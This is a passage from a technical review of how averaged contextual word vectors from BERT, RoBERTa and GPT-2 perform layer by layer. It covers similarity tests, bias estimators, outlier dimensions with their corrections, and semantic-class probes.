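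Averaging some words over fewer sentences than others can also distort the cosines between their vectors. A rare word's average retains more of the variation specific to individual sentences. This variation makes the vector longer without moving it closer to any other word's vector, which lowers its cosines with all other words.

### Does variance explain the shift?

Bommasani and colleagues inferred from the scores that a word's vectors vary more around their mean in later layers, and that averaging helps by reducing this variance. They did not measure the variance directly, but the fall in self-similarity with depth supports their inference.

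If the invented example is right, later layers should gain more from extra sentences, and their figures on two datasets are consistent with this. On SimVerb-3500, layer 1 of BERT-base was best at N = 10,000 with 0.304, so layer 4 cannot have scored higher than that. At N = 500,000, layer 1 reached 0.355 and layer 4 reached 0.385. Layer 1 therefore gained 0.051 and layer 4 at least 0.081. On SimLex-999, the same reasoning gives a gain of 0.045 for layer 1 and at least 0.054 for layer 3.

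At N = 500,000, BERT-large's layer 6 scored 0.5116 on SimLex-999 and layer 1 scored 0.5114, which is practically a tie, so the jump in the best layer is weaker evidence than it appears. The later move to layer 15 has better support. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (Gupta and Jaggi, 2021) repeated the averaging on a Wikipedia corpus of about 54 million sentences. Layer 15 was again the best for SimLex-999, with 0.540, while layer 7, the best layer across all the paper's tests, scored 0.521. In BERT-base, the best layers moved one layer further, to 4 on SimLex-999 and 5 on SimVerb-3500.

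Their scores also level off, as expected from the example. BERT-base's best score on SimLex-999 rose only from 0.513 in Bommasani and colleagues' results at N = 1,000,000 to 0.522 with the whole corpus, and its score on WS353 fell slightly.

Besides reducing variance, a larger N leaves fewer words with isolated vectors. Many rare words probably had them at N = 10,000, and hardly any would have at 100,000. Isolated vectors may fit in particularly badly with sentence averages at later layers, where context has had more effect, so some of the early movement towards later layers could come from these words getting real sentences for the first time. This would not explain the move to layer 15, because by then nearly every word should have had dozens of sentences. Giving each word the same number of sentences would separate the two effects, and Vulić and colleagues ran such an experiment with 10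 and 100 sentences per word.

The number of sentences averaged can change which layer is best on a given test, but it doesn't determine that layer by itself. With only ten sentences per word, Garí Soler and colleagues found that the best layer of BERT-base was 6 for one-sense nouns, 11 for one-sense verbs, and 10 for nouns and verbs with several senses. Bommasani and colleagues never found a best layer above 4 in the same model, even with fifty times as many sentences per word on average. The two studies used different words and a different standard of similarity, and two thirds of the word pairs in Garí Soler and colleagues' study included a word split into several tokens.

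Bommasani and colleagues leave open why reducing variance helps, but suggest that it may counteract the tendency of all vectors to point the same way. Averaging by itself should strengthen that tendency. With s = 0.7 and b = 0.3, single vectors of unrelated words have an average cosine of 0.3. With full averages, the cosine rises to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, because averaging keeps the common direction and removes the deviations that lowered the cosine.

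### Measuring social bias in averaged vectors

Bommasani and colleagues also used averaged vectors as a stand-in for BERT when they measured social bias, for instance how strongly the vectors of professions were associated with male or female words. They averaged over 20 sentences per word and found the results fairly stable with 50 or 100.

They compared four published estimators. Let w be the vector of a profession, and let a₁ and a₂ be the mean vectors of the male and female words. Each estimator averages one of these quantities over all the professions:

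- |cos(w, g)|, where g is the main direction of the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" (Bolukbasi and colleagues)
- |cos(w, a₁) − cos(w, a₂)| (Garg and colleagues, cosine version)
- the absolute difference between the distance from w to a₁ and the distance from w to a₂ (Garg and colleagues, distance version)
- the average of |cos(w, a)| over all the individual male and female words a (Manzini and colleagues)

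Gender bias in BERT-base rose with depth up to layer 11 when measured with Manzini's estimator. With the distance version of Garg's estimator, it was high at both ends of the model and lower in between, and with the cosine version it was mostly flat. Religious bias between layers 2 and 8 rose steadily with one estimator, fell steadily with another and barely changed with a third. Swapping professions for adjectives changed these trends much less than swapping estimators did.

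The estimators also disagree about which model is more biased. These are the gender scores for professions, from layer 3 of BERT-base and layer 6 of BERT-large:

| Estimator | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| Garg, cosine | 0.031 | 0.046 |
| Garg, distance | 0.373 | 0.642 |
| Manzini | 0.319 | 0.234 |

The base model is more biased by two estimators and less biased by two others. At least one of them, Manzini's, may measure something other than bias, because the form used here never subtracts one group's value from the other's. If every vector in a layer pointed almost the same way, Manzini's estimate would approach 1 even if each profession were exactly as close to "he" as to "she". Its peak at layer 11 fits this reading, since Ethayarajh found that random words in BERT have a much higher average cosine similarity at the second-to-last layer than at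 the last. The distance version has a different weakness, which is that it depends on vector length, and length can differ between layers. It agreed with the cosine version when Bommasani and colleagues rescaled all vectors to the same length.

Coding errors are another source of conflicting results in this field. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, re-ran several bias tests for contextual models and traced some disagreements in the literature to shared code that mistakenly retrieved vectors for characters instead of words. Correcting such errors brought published results closer together, but it cannot settle the disagreement here, because one team applied all four estimators to the same vectors.

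Averaging also hides how bias varies with context. An average vector for "woman" gives a single bias score, which might describe few of the sentences that went into it. Guo and Caliskan (2020) illustrate this variation in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*. BERT completed a sentence about what men or women excel in with "science" for one and "sports" for the other, but completed a sentence about what a man or a woman is known for with "wit" both times. They therefore sampled Reddit comments containing the test words, measured the bias many times with different contexts, and reported the spread along with a combined estimate. The size of the bias varied greatly with context.

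### The corpus inside the average

The same difficulty affects any property that a researcher finds in an averaged vector. The average depends on both the model and the sentences, and the sentences carry information about the word that may not be in any single vector.

Suppose a layer has a coordinate that is 1 when the sentence contains a verb of eating and 0 otherwise, and that such verbs occur in 30% of the sentences with "banana" and 1% of those with "brick". In "she dropped the banana", the coordinate is 0, just as it is in most sentences about bricks. Over 50 sentences, its mean will be close to 0.30 for "banana", give or take 0.06, and close to 0.01 for "brick". The layer encodes only whether a sentence contains an eating verb, but averaging turns this into the fraction of a word's sentences that contain one. A linear probe trained on such averages could separate foods from building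 materials almost perfectly, which might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the layer encodes edibility.

This may help explain why general properties seem easier to read from later layers. Vectors from those layers contain more context, so averaging them collects more of these counts. A late layer could therefore predict edibility well even if none of its individual vectors encoded that the banana itself is edible.

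Counts of this kind can produce word vectors that score about as well as BERT's on similarity tests. Gupta and Jaggi trained Sent2Vec, a method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, on the same Wikipedia text they used for BERT. Its average score over five similarity tests was 0.556. Averaged vectors from BERT-base reached 0.543 at their best overall layer, and those from BERT-large reached 0.578. BERT-base did better than Sent2Vec on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, so the model contributes something. But a good score for an averaged vector does not by itself show that the information was in BERT before it processed the sentences.

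The meaning that a word's average vector represents also depends on the corpus. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) proposes that an average over representative sentences should lie very close to the word's predominant sense. If 70% of the sampled sentences use "mouse" for the animal and 30% for the device, the average is 0.7 times the mean animal vector plus 0.3 times the mean device vector, so it is closer to the animal vector. Sampling sentences from a computer magazine instead would move it closer to the device vector, with no change to BERT.

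There are three ways to check how much of a result comes from the sentences. The first is to probe isolated vectors, which the model produces when given a word without a sentence. If the probe can read a property from them, the property must come from the model, because no corpus supplied it. Failure proves little, because isolated vectors are poor in general. The second is to train the probe on averaged vectors for some words and test it on single occurrences of other words, in sentences such as "she dropped the banana" that give no clue to the answer. If the probe still works, the property is present in individual vectors. The third is to hide the target word from the model, which measures how much the surrounding words supply on their own.

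## Which layers agree with human similarity judgements

Bommasani and colleagues found that BERT's early layers usually agreed best with human similarity ratings. Vulić and colleagues found the same pattern across more languages and tasks, and concluded that BERT holds most of its information about word types in its lower layers. But both teams compared vectors by cosine similarity, which outlier dimensions can distort. In BERT, this distortion is worst in the upper layers.

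### Scores by layer

Vulić and colleagues used a separate 12-layer BERT for each of six languages (English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish), along with multilingual BERT. They built vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in each language, either from the word alone or by averaging over up to 10 or up to 100 sentences containing it. They drew the sentences from a random sample of one million per language, taken from European Parliament debates for English, German and Finnish. If a word never occurred in the sample, they used the vector built from the word alone.

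The similarity test had 1,888 word pairs per language. The analogy task used the vectors to find the last word of "a is to b as c is to …". The dictionary task used 5,000 translation pairs to map one language's vectors onto another's, then tried to find the translations of 2,000 other words. A retrieval task used the mapped vectors to find documents in another language. In the fifth task, a trained network classified how two words were related, for instance as synonyms or as part and whole.

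These are some of the scores for single layers, with averages over up to 100 sentences:

| Layer | English similarity | Finnish similarity | English analogies | English–German dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.503 | 0.445 | 0.220 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.445 | 0.293 | 0.379 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.436 | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.430 | 0.293 | 0.394 |
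| 5 | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.393 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.240 | 0.373 |
| 7 | 0.435 | 0.404 | 0.217 | 0.358 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.374 | 0.199 | 0.311 |
| 9 | 0.361 | 0.346 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| 10 | 0.362 | 0.333 | 0.189 | 0.273 |
| 11 | 0.372 | 0.324 | 0.221 | 0.264 |
| 12 | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.229 | 0.287 |

In all nine combinations of task and language for which they published such scores, the best layer was between 1 and 5. English similarity scores hardly change from layer 0 to layer 4, so the peak at layer 1 means little by itself. Even layer 0, which contains no information from other words, scores within 0.01 of the best layer. The drop in scores after layer 4 does need an explanation.

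Using more sentences made little difference. On the dictionary task, with layers 0 to 8 averaged together, the mean score over ten language pairs was 0.398 for isolated vectors, 0.404 with 10 sentences and 0.406 with 100. The last two scores are close partly because a word that occurs only eight times in the million sentences, for example, gets the same vector whether the limit is 10 or 100. The published single-layer scores cover only the 100-sentence vectors, so they don't show whether the best layer changes with the number of sentences.

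Including the start marker and the separator in a word's average made the vectors worse. For isolated vectors averaged over all layers, the mean dictionary score fell from 0.396 to 0.340.

### Averaging over layers

Vulić and colleagues found that the best average over layers beat every individual layer, but the gain varied widely between tasks. For English similarity, the best score of any kind was 0.518, barely above the 0.513 of layer 1 alone. On the English–German dictionary task, the average of all 13 layers scored 0.542, compared with 0.400 for the best individual layer.

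The dictionary score also rose each time they added higher layers to the average:

| Layers averaged | English–German dictionary |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.401 |
| 0–4 | 0.459 |
| 0–6 | 0.504 |
| 0–8 | 0.532 |
| 0–10 | 0.540 |
| 0–12 | 0.542 |

Layers 7 and 8 are worse than layer 3 when used alone, but adding them to the average still helps, so they must contain useful information that the lower layers lack or encode less clearly. For English similarity, however, adding layers above the fourth slightly lowered the score.

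The most striking evidence for the lower layers comes from Vulić and colleagues. Averaging the bottom six layers gave a similarity score of 0.561, and averaging the top six gave 0.218. (Their detailed results show that the two sets were actually layers 0 to 6 and layers 6 to 12.) Both figures are means over several languages, and both come from isolated vectors, which do especially badly in the upper layers. On the English–German dictionary task, layer 12 scored 0.104 with isolated vectors and 0.287 with vectors averaged over sentences. The similarity scores therefore probably exaggerate the difference between lower and upper layers for anyone who averages over contexts.

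With the same isolated vectors, the upper layers do about as well as the lower ones on the relation task. On English, the trained network scored 0.699 with layers 0 to 6, 0.704 with layers 6 to 12, and 0.683 with layer 12 alone. It scored 0.473 with vectors of random numbers, so it can get much of its score just by recognising words, but layer 12 adds about 0.2. The upper layers evidently contain information about how words are related that a trained network can find. They fail only in the tasks that compare vectors directly.

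### How one coordinate can swamp the cosine

Suppose a model has two ordinary coordinates, with the values (2, 1) for "banana", (1, 2) for "cherry" and (−1, 2) for "brick". The cosine of "banana" and "cherry" is 0.80, and that of "banana" and "brick" is 0. Now add a third coordinate with much larger values:

| Third coordinate for banana, cherry and brick | banana–cherry | banana–brick |
|---|---|---|
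| none | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| 20, 5, 20 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 20, 5, 20, after subtracting the mean | −0.82 | 0.83 |
| 20, 5, 20, after standardising | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The last two rows assume that the third coordinate has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 over a large corpus, and that the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

When all three words have the value 20 in the third coordinate, every pair looks nearly identical. Researchers call vectors anisotropic when random pairs have a high average cosine. The shared 20 would not affect a similarity test, which uses only the order of the pairs, because "cherry" is still closer to "banana" than "brick" is. If "cherry" has a 5 instead, "brick" becomes the closer of the two. The first two coordinates haven't changed, but they now contribute almost nothing to the result.

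Subtracting the mean does not restore the order, because the third coordinate still varies far more than the others. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which puts all three on the same scale and restores the order.

Even a constant large value can do harm. It left the order alone here because the three words have equally long vectors in the first two coordinates. If every vector has the same large value c in one coordinate, and a and b are the remaining parts of two vectors, then their cosine is approximately

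1 − |a − b|² / (2c²)

The test then ranks pairs by the distance between a and b rather than the angle. A word whose remaining part is unusually long will look unlike nearly every other word.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is possible to work out how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa and two other models. The contribution of coordinate i to the cosine of u and v is

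CC_i(u, v) = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

Across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text, a single coordinate supplied 88% of the average cosine similarity in BERT's layer 11. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13%.

A coordinate can raise all cosines without affecting their order, so they also removed the three coordinates that contributed most and recalculated the cosines. The r² in the table is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones account for. A value near 1 means that the removal changed little.

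| Layer | BERT: average cosine | Share from top three | r² without them | RoBERTa: average cosine | Share from top three | r² without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 27% | 0.997 | 0.14 | 79% | 0.770 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 61% | 0.848 | 0.44 | 94% | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 79% | 0.449 | 0.67 | 97% | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 68% | 0.398 | 0.69 | 94% | 0.235 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 89% | 0.048 | 0.70 | 95% | 0.319 |
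| 12 | 0.37 | 70% | 0.214 | 0.75 | 95% | 0.301 |

In BERT, the cosine depends increasingly on the outlier up to layer 11, and somewhat less at layer 12. Vulić and colleagues' English similarity scores show a similar pattern, falling and then recovering slightly. The rank correlation between those scores and r² over the 13 layers is 0.85, but this is only suggestive, because any two quantities that decline with depth would correlate. In RoBERTa, outliers dominate from layer 1 onwards.

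In BERT's layer 12, one coordinate may distort cosine similarity because its value is large and nearly constant, not because it varies. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the coordinate with the highest variance in that layer hardly changed the Euclidean distances between vectors (r² = 0.99), but removing the coordinate that contributed most to cosine similarity changed the cosines a great deal.

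The problem is probably smaller for word lists than the r² values suggest. The token pairs came from running text, and outlier coordinates take unusual values at the first position in the input and at full stops, which similarity tests don't include. Layer 11 also scored 0.372 on English similarity, which it could not have done if a single irrelevant coordinate determined almost the whole order of its cosines.

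Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the models rely on these coordinates by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how the predicted words changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than in the other models' last layers.

Outlier coordinates also affect self-similarity. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, words had high self-similarity at every layer of every model. So outliers cause some of the decline in self-similarity that Ethayarajh measured in BERT's later layers. This weakens, but does not refute, the argument that later layers must be averaged over more sentences because context changes their vectors more.

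### Where the outliers come from

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, located the outliers in about 3.6 million vectors from each model. In base BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors. In base RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest value in 88%. The large versions of both models also have outliers.

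They traced the outliers to the position embeddings that both models add to their input. In BERT, only the embedding for the first position, which always holds the start marker, has an extreme value at coordinate 557. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest in nearly every position embedding from the fourth onwards.

An extreme value at BERT's first position does not explain the extreme values in all the other words' vectors. Luo and colleagues point to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The gains and biases are the same at every position, and some are unusually large at the outlier coordinates, so layer normalisation produces an outlier in every word's vector. The residual stream then carries it up through the model.

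To test the link with position, they trained two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia. The model with position embeddings developed an outlier, this time at coordinate 81, and the one without them did not. But the second model could hardly predict words. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first. It had learned so little that it might lack outliers for some reason other than the missing position embeddings.

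Position is also unlikely to fully explain the outlier in BERT's upper layers. In a probing experiment, Luo and colleagues could recover a word's position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers, but less and less accurately from higher ones. The outlier's share of the average cosine similarity grows over many of those higher layers.

Word frequency is another possible source of outlier coordinates. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined outliers in the last layer of newer language models and found that they help the model predict frequent words. Most of those coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, whereas BERT's coordinate 557 was, so these may be two different phenomena.

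If an outlier depends on position, its value varies from sentence to sentence, and averaging over 200 sentences should make it roughly equal for all words. If it depends on frequency, averaging would not even out the differences between words, because a word's frequency is the same in every sentence. The outlier would then make common words look similar to each other whatever they mean.

### Similarity scores after correction

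To standardise a layer's vectors, a researcher computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate over many occurrences, and replaces each value h with

z = (h − μ) / σ

Standardising each coordinate before or after context averaging gives the same result, provided that μ and σ come from single occurrences. Taking σ from the averaged vectors would be riskier. Averaging shrinks variation much more in coordinates that depend mainly on position than in coordinates that depend on the word, and dividing by the smaller σ would undo this shrinkage.

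Another correction, called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean vector and then removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most. The usual rule is to remove one direction per hundred coordinates, which gives seven for the base models, whose vectors have 768. A third option replaces each value with its rank within the vector, so that an outlier affects the result only through its rank, however extreme its value.

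Timkey and van Schijndel applied these corrections to context-averaged vectors. They averaged each word over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and used the same four sets of word pairs as Bommasani and colleagues, leaving out words with too few sentences. Standardising worked best, improving the average correlation with human ratings at all layers except the early ones of BERT. The late layers then did at least as well as the middle ones. Using ranks also helped at every layer, though often less than standardising. They concluded that information about word meaning persists to the top of the model and that outliers hide it.

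Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, also worked with averaged vectors. They used 50 to 200 Wikipedia sentences per word and corrected each occurrence before averaging. These are their results for base BERT on SimLex-999:

| Layer | Uncorrected | Standardised | All-but-the-top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.445 | 0.432 | 0.441 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.444 | 0.450 |
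| 2 | 0.481 | 0.459 | 0.473 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.467 | 0.483 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.490 | 0.514 |
| 6 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.537 |
| 7 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.549 |
| 8 | 0.539 | 0.541 | 0.565 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 0.567 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.542 |
| 11 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.528 |
| 12 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.560 |

Without correction, the score drops by 0.051 from the best layer to layer 12. Standardising reduces the drop to 0.014, and all-but-the-top reduces it to 0.007. The other tests show a similar pattern. On the average of all eleven similarity and analogy scores for BERT, standardising moves the best layer from 8 to 10 and raises layer 12's score from 0.530 to 0.603.

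Standardising slightly reduces how well BERT's first few layers agree with human similarity judgements, probably because it gives every coordinate the same weight, including those that carry little information about the word. When no outlier coordinate dominates the cosine, this equal weighting hurts more than it helps.

Sajjad and colleagues' uncorrected scores are surprising because they peak at layer 8, whereas Bommasani and colleagues found that layer 3 of the same model was best on SimLex-999. The number of sentences per word may be part of the reason. Sajjad and colleagues required at least 50 for each word, while Vulić and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues used isolated vectors for words without any. Since isolated vectors perform badly in the upper layers, even a modest number of them would lower those layers' scores. This can't fully explain the difference, because layer 3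 was still the best in Bommasani and colleagues' largest sample, where hardly any words would have needed isolated vectors.

For RoBERTa, the two studies of corrected vectors disagree about the last two layers. Sajjad and colleagues found that standardising helped from layer 1 to layer 10 but that scores fell sharply in the last two, while Timkey and van Schijndel found an improvement there too. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the last two layers have very low variance, so standardising amplifies noise. Equally low variance in every coordinate would not explain the drop, because multiplying all coordinates by the same number leaves the cosine unchanged. The noise would have to be concentrated in particular coordinates.

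### Evidence from single occurrences and sentences

Luo and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero in the vectors of single word occurrences, then used the cosine between two vectors to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They did not test context-averaged vectors. BERT's best accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4%, and its best layer moved from 7 to 10. RoBERTa's best accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.9%, and its best layer moved from 10 to 11. The gains are small, and the researchers chose the best layer and threshold on the same data they used to measure accuracy.

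They also trained linear classifiers for sentiment on sentence vectors, with and without the outliers. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, which is expected because a linear classifier can give an unhelpful coordinate a weight near zero.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested the same correction on sentence vectors, comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 models. In nine of the models, including RoBERTa, a few directions accounted for much of the variance. Removing the top ten directions from these models' vectors raised the cosine's average correlation with the correct answers from 0.324 to 0.417. It also erased 87% of the advantage that rank-based and similar measures had over the cosine. Removing ten random directions erased only 10%, so the benefit does not come merely from having fewer dimensions.

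In the other ten models, removing the top directions made the cosine slightly worse. Parupudi takes this to mean that those directions carry useful information. Multilingual BERT was one of these ten models, which is a reason to measure a model's outliers before correcting for them.

In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested whether vectors with a high cosine contain the same information. They compared the start marker's vector with the average of the sentence's token vectors. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, the two were almost at right angles, yet linear probes performed about equally well with either on tests of grammar and meaning. In a multilingual RoBERTa, the two vectors were very close, but their probe results differed widely.

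### What remains of the early-layer advantage

BERT's early layers, including layer 0, agree well with human similarity judgements even without correcting for outliers. Outliers have little influence on the cosine at layers 0 and 1, so correcting for them changes the scores there by only about 0.02.

Most of the decline in the upper layers seems to come from using cosine similarity. Standardising context-averaged vectors nearly removes the decline, and a trained network can identify word relations from the upper layers as well as from the lower ones. Newer models also keep information about words in every layer. Rizwan and colleagues found that shared wording made sentences look misleadingly similar in all the layers they tested.

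Vulić and colleagues did not standardise their vectors, and it is uncertain how much of the decline they found would disappear if they had. Their English similarity score fell by 0.123 from the best layer to layer 12, more than twice the drop in Sajjad and colleagues' uncorrected scores. Some of the difference may arise because Vulić and colleagues used isolated vectors for missing words.

Neither standardising nor removing the top directions uses the human ratings, so these corrections could hardly produce agreement with people if the upper layers' vectors did not already contain the basis for it. However, a corrected score is not necessarily the true similarity between two words. Standardising is another choice of weights, so a standardised cosine is arguably no more faithful to the model than a raw one, and removing the top directions also discards whatever else they contain.

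The corrected scores suggest that base BERT represents similarity best in its later middle layers. In Sajjad and colleagues' standardised results, layer 9 scores 0.100 higher than layer 1. Timkey and van Schijndel's findings also fit with an advantage for later layers, but the evidence for the exact position of the peak comes mainly from one study, and layers 8 to 12 have similar scores.

Some recent work still uses uncorrected cosines from the last layer. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares the word similarities implied by language models' behaviour with those in their internal vectors, uses BERT as one of its baselines. It places each word in a fixed prompt and takes the cosine at the final layer. Because this baseline uses a single context and a layer where outliers distort the cosine, it may well understate how much information about word similarity BERT's vectors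 contain.

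## Which layers predict semantic classes and rated features

Trained probes tend to peak at later layers than similarity tests, even when both use the same vectors. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, found a wide gap in a 24-layer GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. They averaged each word's vectors over up to 500 sentences. On five similarity tests, the best layer was between 2 and 8. They also trained linear probes to predict properties such as "is round" or "grows on trees", which people had listed for 638 concepts, and these probes did best at layers 21 to 23. Outlier dimensions may account for part of the gap, since the similarity tests used ordinary cosines.

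### How a probe can improve while cosine gets worse

The two methods can disagree even in a model without outliers. Suppose a layer records edibility in one coordinate, with an average of +g for foods and −g for other things, and a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The remaining coordinates record topic, grammar and so on, and have a combined variance of V. A probe that reads only the edibility coordinate classifies a share Φ(g) of the words correctly, where Φ(g) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below g. The cosine uses every coordinate. On average, two foods have a higher cosine than a food and a non-food, by about

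2g² / (g² + 1 + V)

Here are two invented layers:

| | g | V | Probe accuracy | Cosine advantage of two foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 1 | 8 | 84% | 0.20 |
| Late layer | 2 | 75 | 98% | 0.10 |

The late layer separates foods from other things more clearly, but it also contains far more that is unrelated to food, all of which affects the cosine. Standardising would not help if V were spread evenly over hundreds of small coordinates.

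### Semantic classes in Wikipedia

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, trained probes on base BERT to tell what kind of thing a word names. Their data came from Wiki-PSE, a Wikipedia corpus in which about 17 million words have labels from 34 classes, such as food, organisation and person. The labels depend on the sentence, so "Roberta" can be labelled as a person, a place or a musical. They sampled at most 100 sentences for each combination of a word and a class.

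Each combination of class and layer had its own probe, an MLP with one hidden layer and a yes-or-no output. Training used about 35,000 words, and the final test used about 44,000 others.

The probes use two kinds of vector. With context-averaged vectors, each word has one vector and the probes have to find every class it belongs to, so both "food" and "organisation" are correct for "apple". With single-sentence vectors, they have to find the class that applies in that sentence. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true memberships that the probes find), pooled over all 34 classes.

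| Layer | Averaged vectors | Single-sentence vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.783 | 0.766 |
| 6 | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| 7 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 8 | 0.802 | 0.810 |
| 9 | 0.806 | 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.828 |
| 11 | 0.808 | 0.830 |
| 12 | 0.806 | 0.831 |

(Zhao and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 11, but their layer 0 already includes self-attention, so it appears here as layer 1.)

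Scores in both columns rise with depth and level off near the top. When the researchers retrained the probes for the upper six layers on averaged vectors with five random seeds, scores varied by only about 0.001. The rise is much larger than this variation, although layers 10 and 11 are effectively tied.

The two columns are only roughly comparable. For single-sentence vectors, Zhao and colleagues count a word-class pair, such as "apple" and "food", as correct if the probe is right in at least half of its sentences. If a probe had an independent 60% chance of being right in each of 100 sentences, it would pass about 98% of these pairs. A score of 0.831 therefore does not mean that the probes classify 83% of sentences correctly.

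The pooled score also depends mostly on a few large classes. People, places, organisations and works of art make up 74% of the combinations in the test set, while foods make up 0.6%. The table therefore mainly shows how well each layer distinguishes kinds of names, and it would hardly change if foods had a different best layer.

### Where the rise with depth comes from

Probes find lasting properties such as edibility more easily in later layers, even though early layers identify the word most clearly. This is partly because the probe is tested on words that were not in its training data. A vector that identifies "banana" perfectly doesn't help a probe trained only on "cherry" and "brick" unless it also has something in common with the vectors of other foods. The surrounding sentences can supply this shared information.

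Zhao and colleagues tested the role of context by limiting how many words BERT received on either side of the target. With the target alone, all layers did about equally badly. Two to four words on each side produced most of the improvement, and the advantage of higher layers was clearest with eight or more. In a sentence beginning "The Azande speak Zande", the probe did not classify "Zande" as a language until the input included "speak". This suggests that later layers do better because they use the context, rather than because BERT gradually retrieves a word's class from memory. But an isolated word is an unusual input for BERT, so the test may underestimate what the model can retrieve.

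The probes can also learn much from context without BERT. In one baseline, Zhao and colleagues gave every word a random vector and represented each target by the mean of the random vectors in its sentence. These vectors contain no information about meaning, yet probes trained on them scored 0.630, close to the 0.645 of BERT's layer 1. With over two million training sentences, a probe can learn which words tend to appear near which classes. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) discusses the difficulty of distinguishing a probe that extracts structure from one that learns the task. When Zhao and colleagues used fastText vectors instead of random ones, the sentence means scored 0.707. BERT matches that only at layer 3, but by layer 12 it is 0.124 ahead, so its upper layers must encode more than which words are nearby.

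The most useful comparison for the averaged vectors is with word2vec vectors trained on the same corpus, which scored 0.787, about the same as BERT's layer 6 and 0.022 below its best layer. BERT's subword embeddings, before any attention, scored 0.652. Averaged vectors from layer 1 scored 0.744, so a single layer of attention followed by averaging produces a large gain. Averaged vectors combine information from many sentences even at the lowest layers, which may be why their scores start higher and rise less than those of single-sentence vectors.

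Probe scores also depend on the probes' weights. Zhao and colleagues trained BERT further to tag parts of speech, then applied the old probes to the new top-layer vectors. The probes' score on the development set fell from 0.835 to 0.072. New probes trained on the same vectors reached 0.735, so most of the class information was still there, but in a form that the old weights did not fit.

### Sixty-five rated features

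Wiki-PSE's classes are yes-or-no labels, mostly for names. Turton and colleagues used ratings that Binder and colleagues published in 2016, which describe ordinary words in much finer detail, using 65 features. The 535 words are 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives, and the features fall into 14 domains such as vision, hearing and emotion. Binder and colleagues chose features that correspond to known kinds of processing in the brain. One question asked how much people think of a chair as having a fixed location, as on a map. According to *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features*, each of the first 242 words received about 30 ratings. "Dog" averages 5.4 out of 6 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while "love" averages 0.8 for vision and 4.5 for cognition.

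Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) report in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* that raters saw an example sentence showing which sense of an ambiguous word was meant, although Turton and colleagues describe the words as rated without context. Such sentences would explain why the scores for "arm" fit the limb. Binder and colleagues did not release the sentences, so later researchers could not give BERT the same ones.

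In their first experiment, Turton and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over 250 random sentences, separately at every layer from 0 up. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to predict each feature from each layer's vectors. Because they had only 535 words, they used 20-fold cross-validation. They split the words into 20 groups, trained on 19 (about 508 words), tested on the other (about 27), and repeated this until every group had been the test group once. The score is the average R² over the 20 tests.

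| Mean R² over 65 features | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer for all features | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| Best layer chosen separately for each feature | 0.678 | 0.692 |

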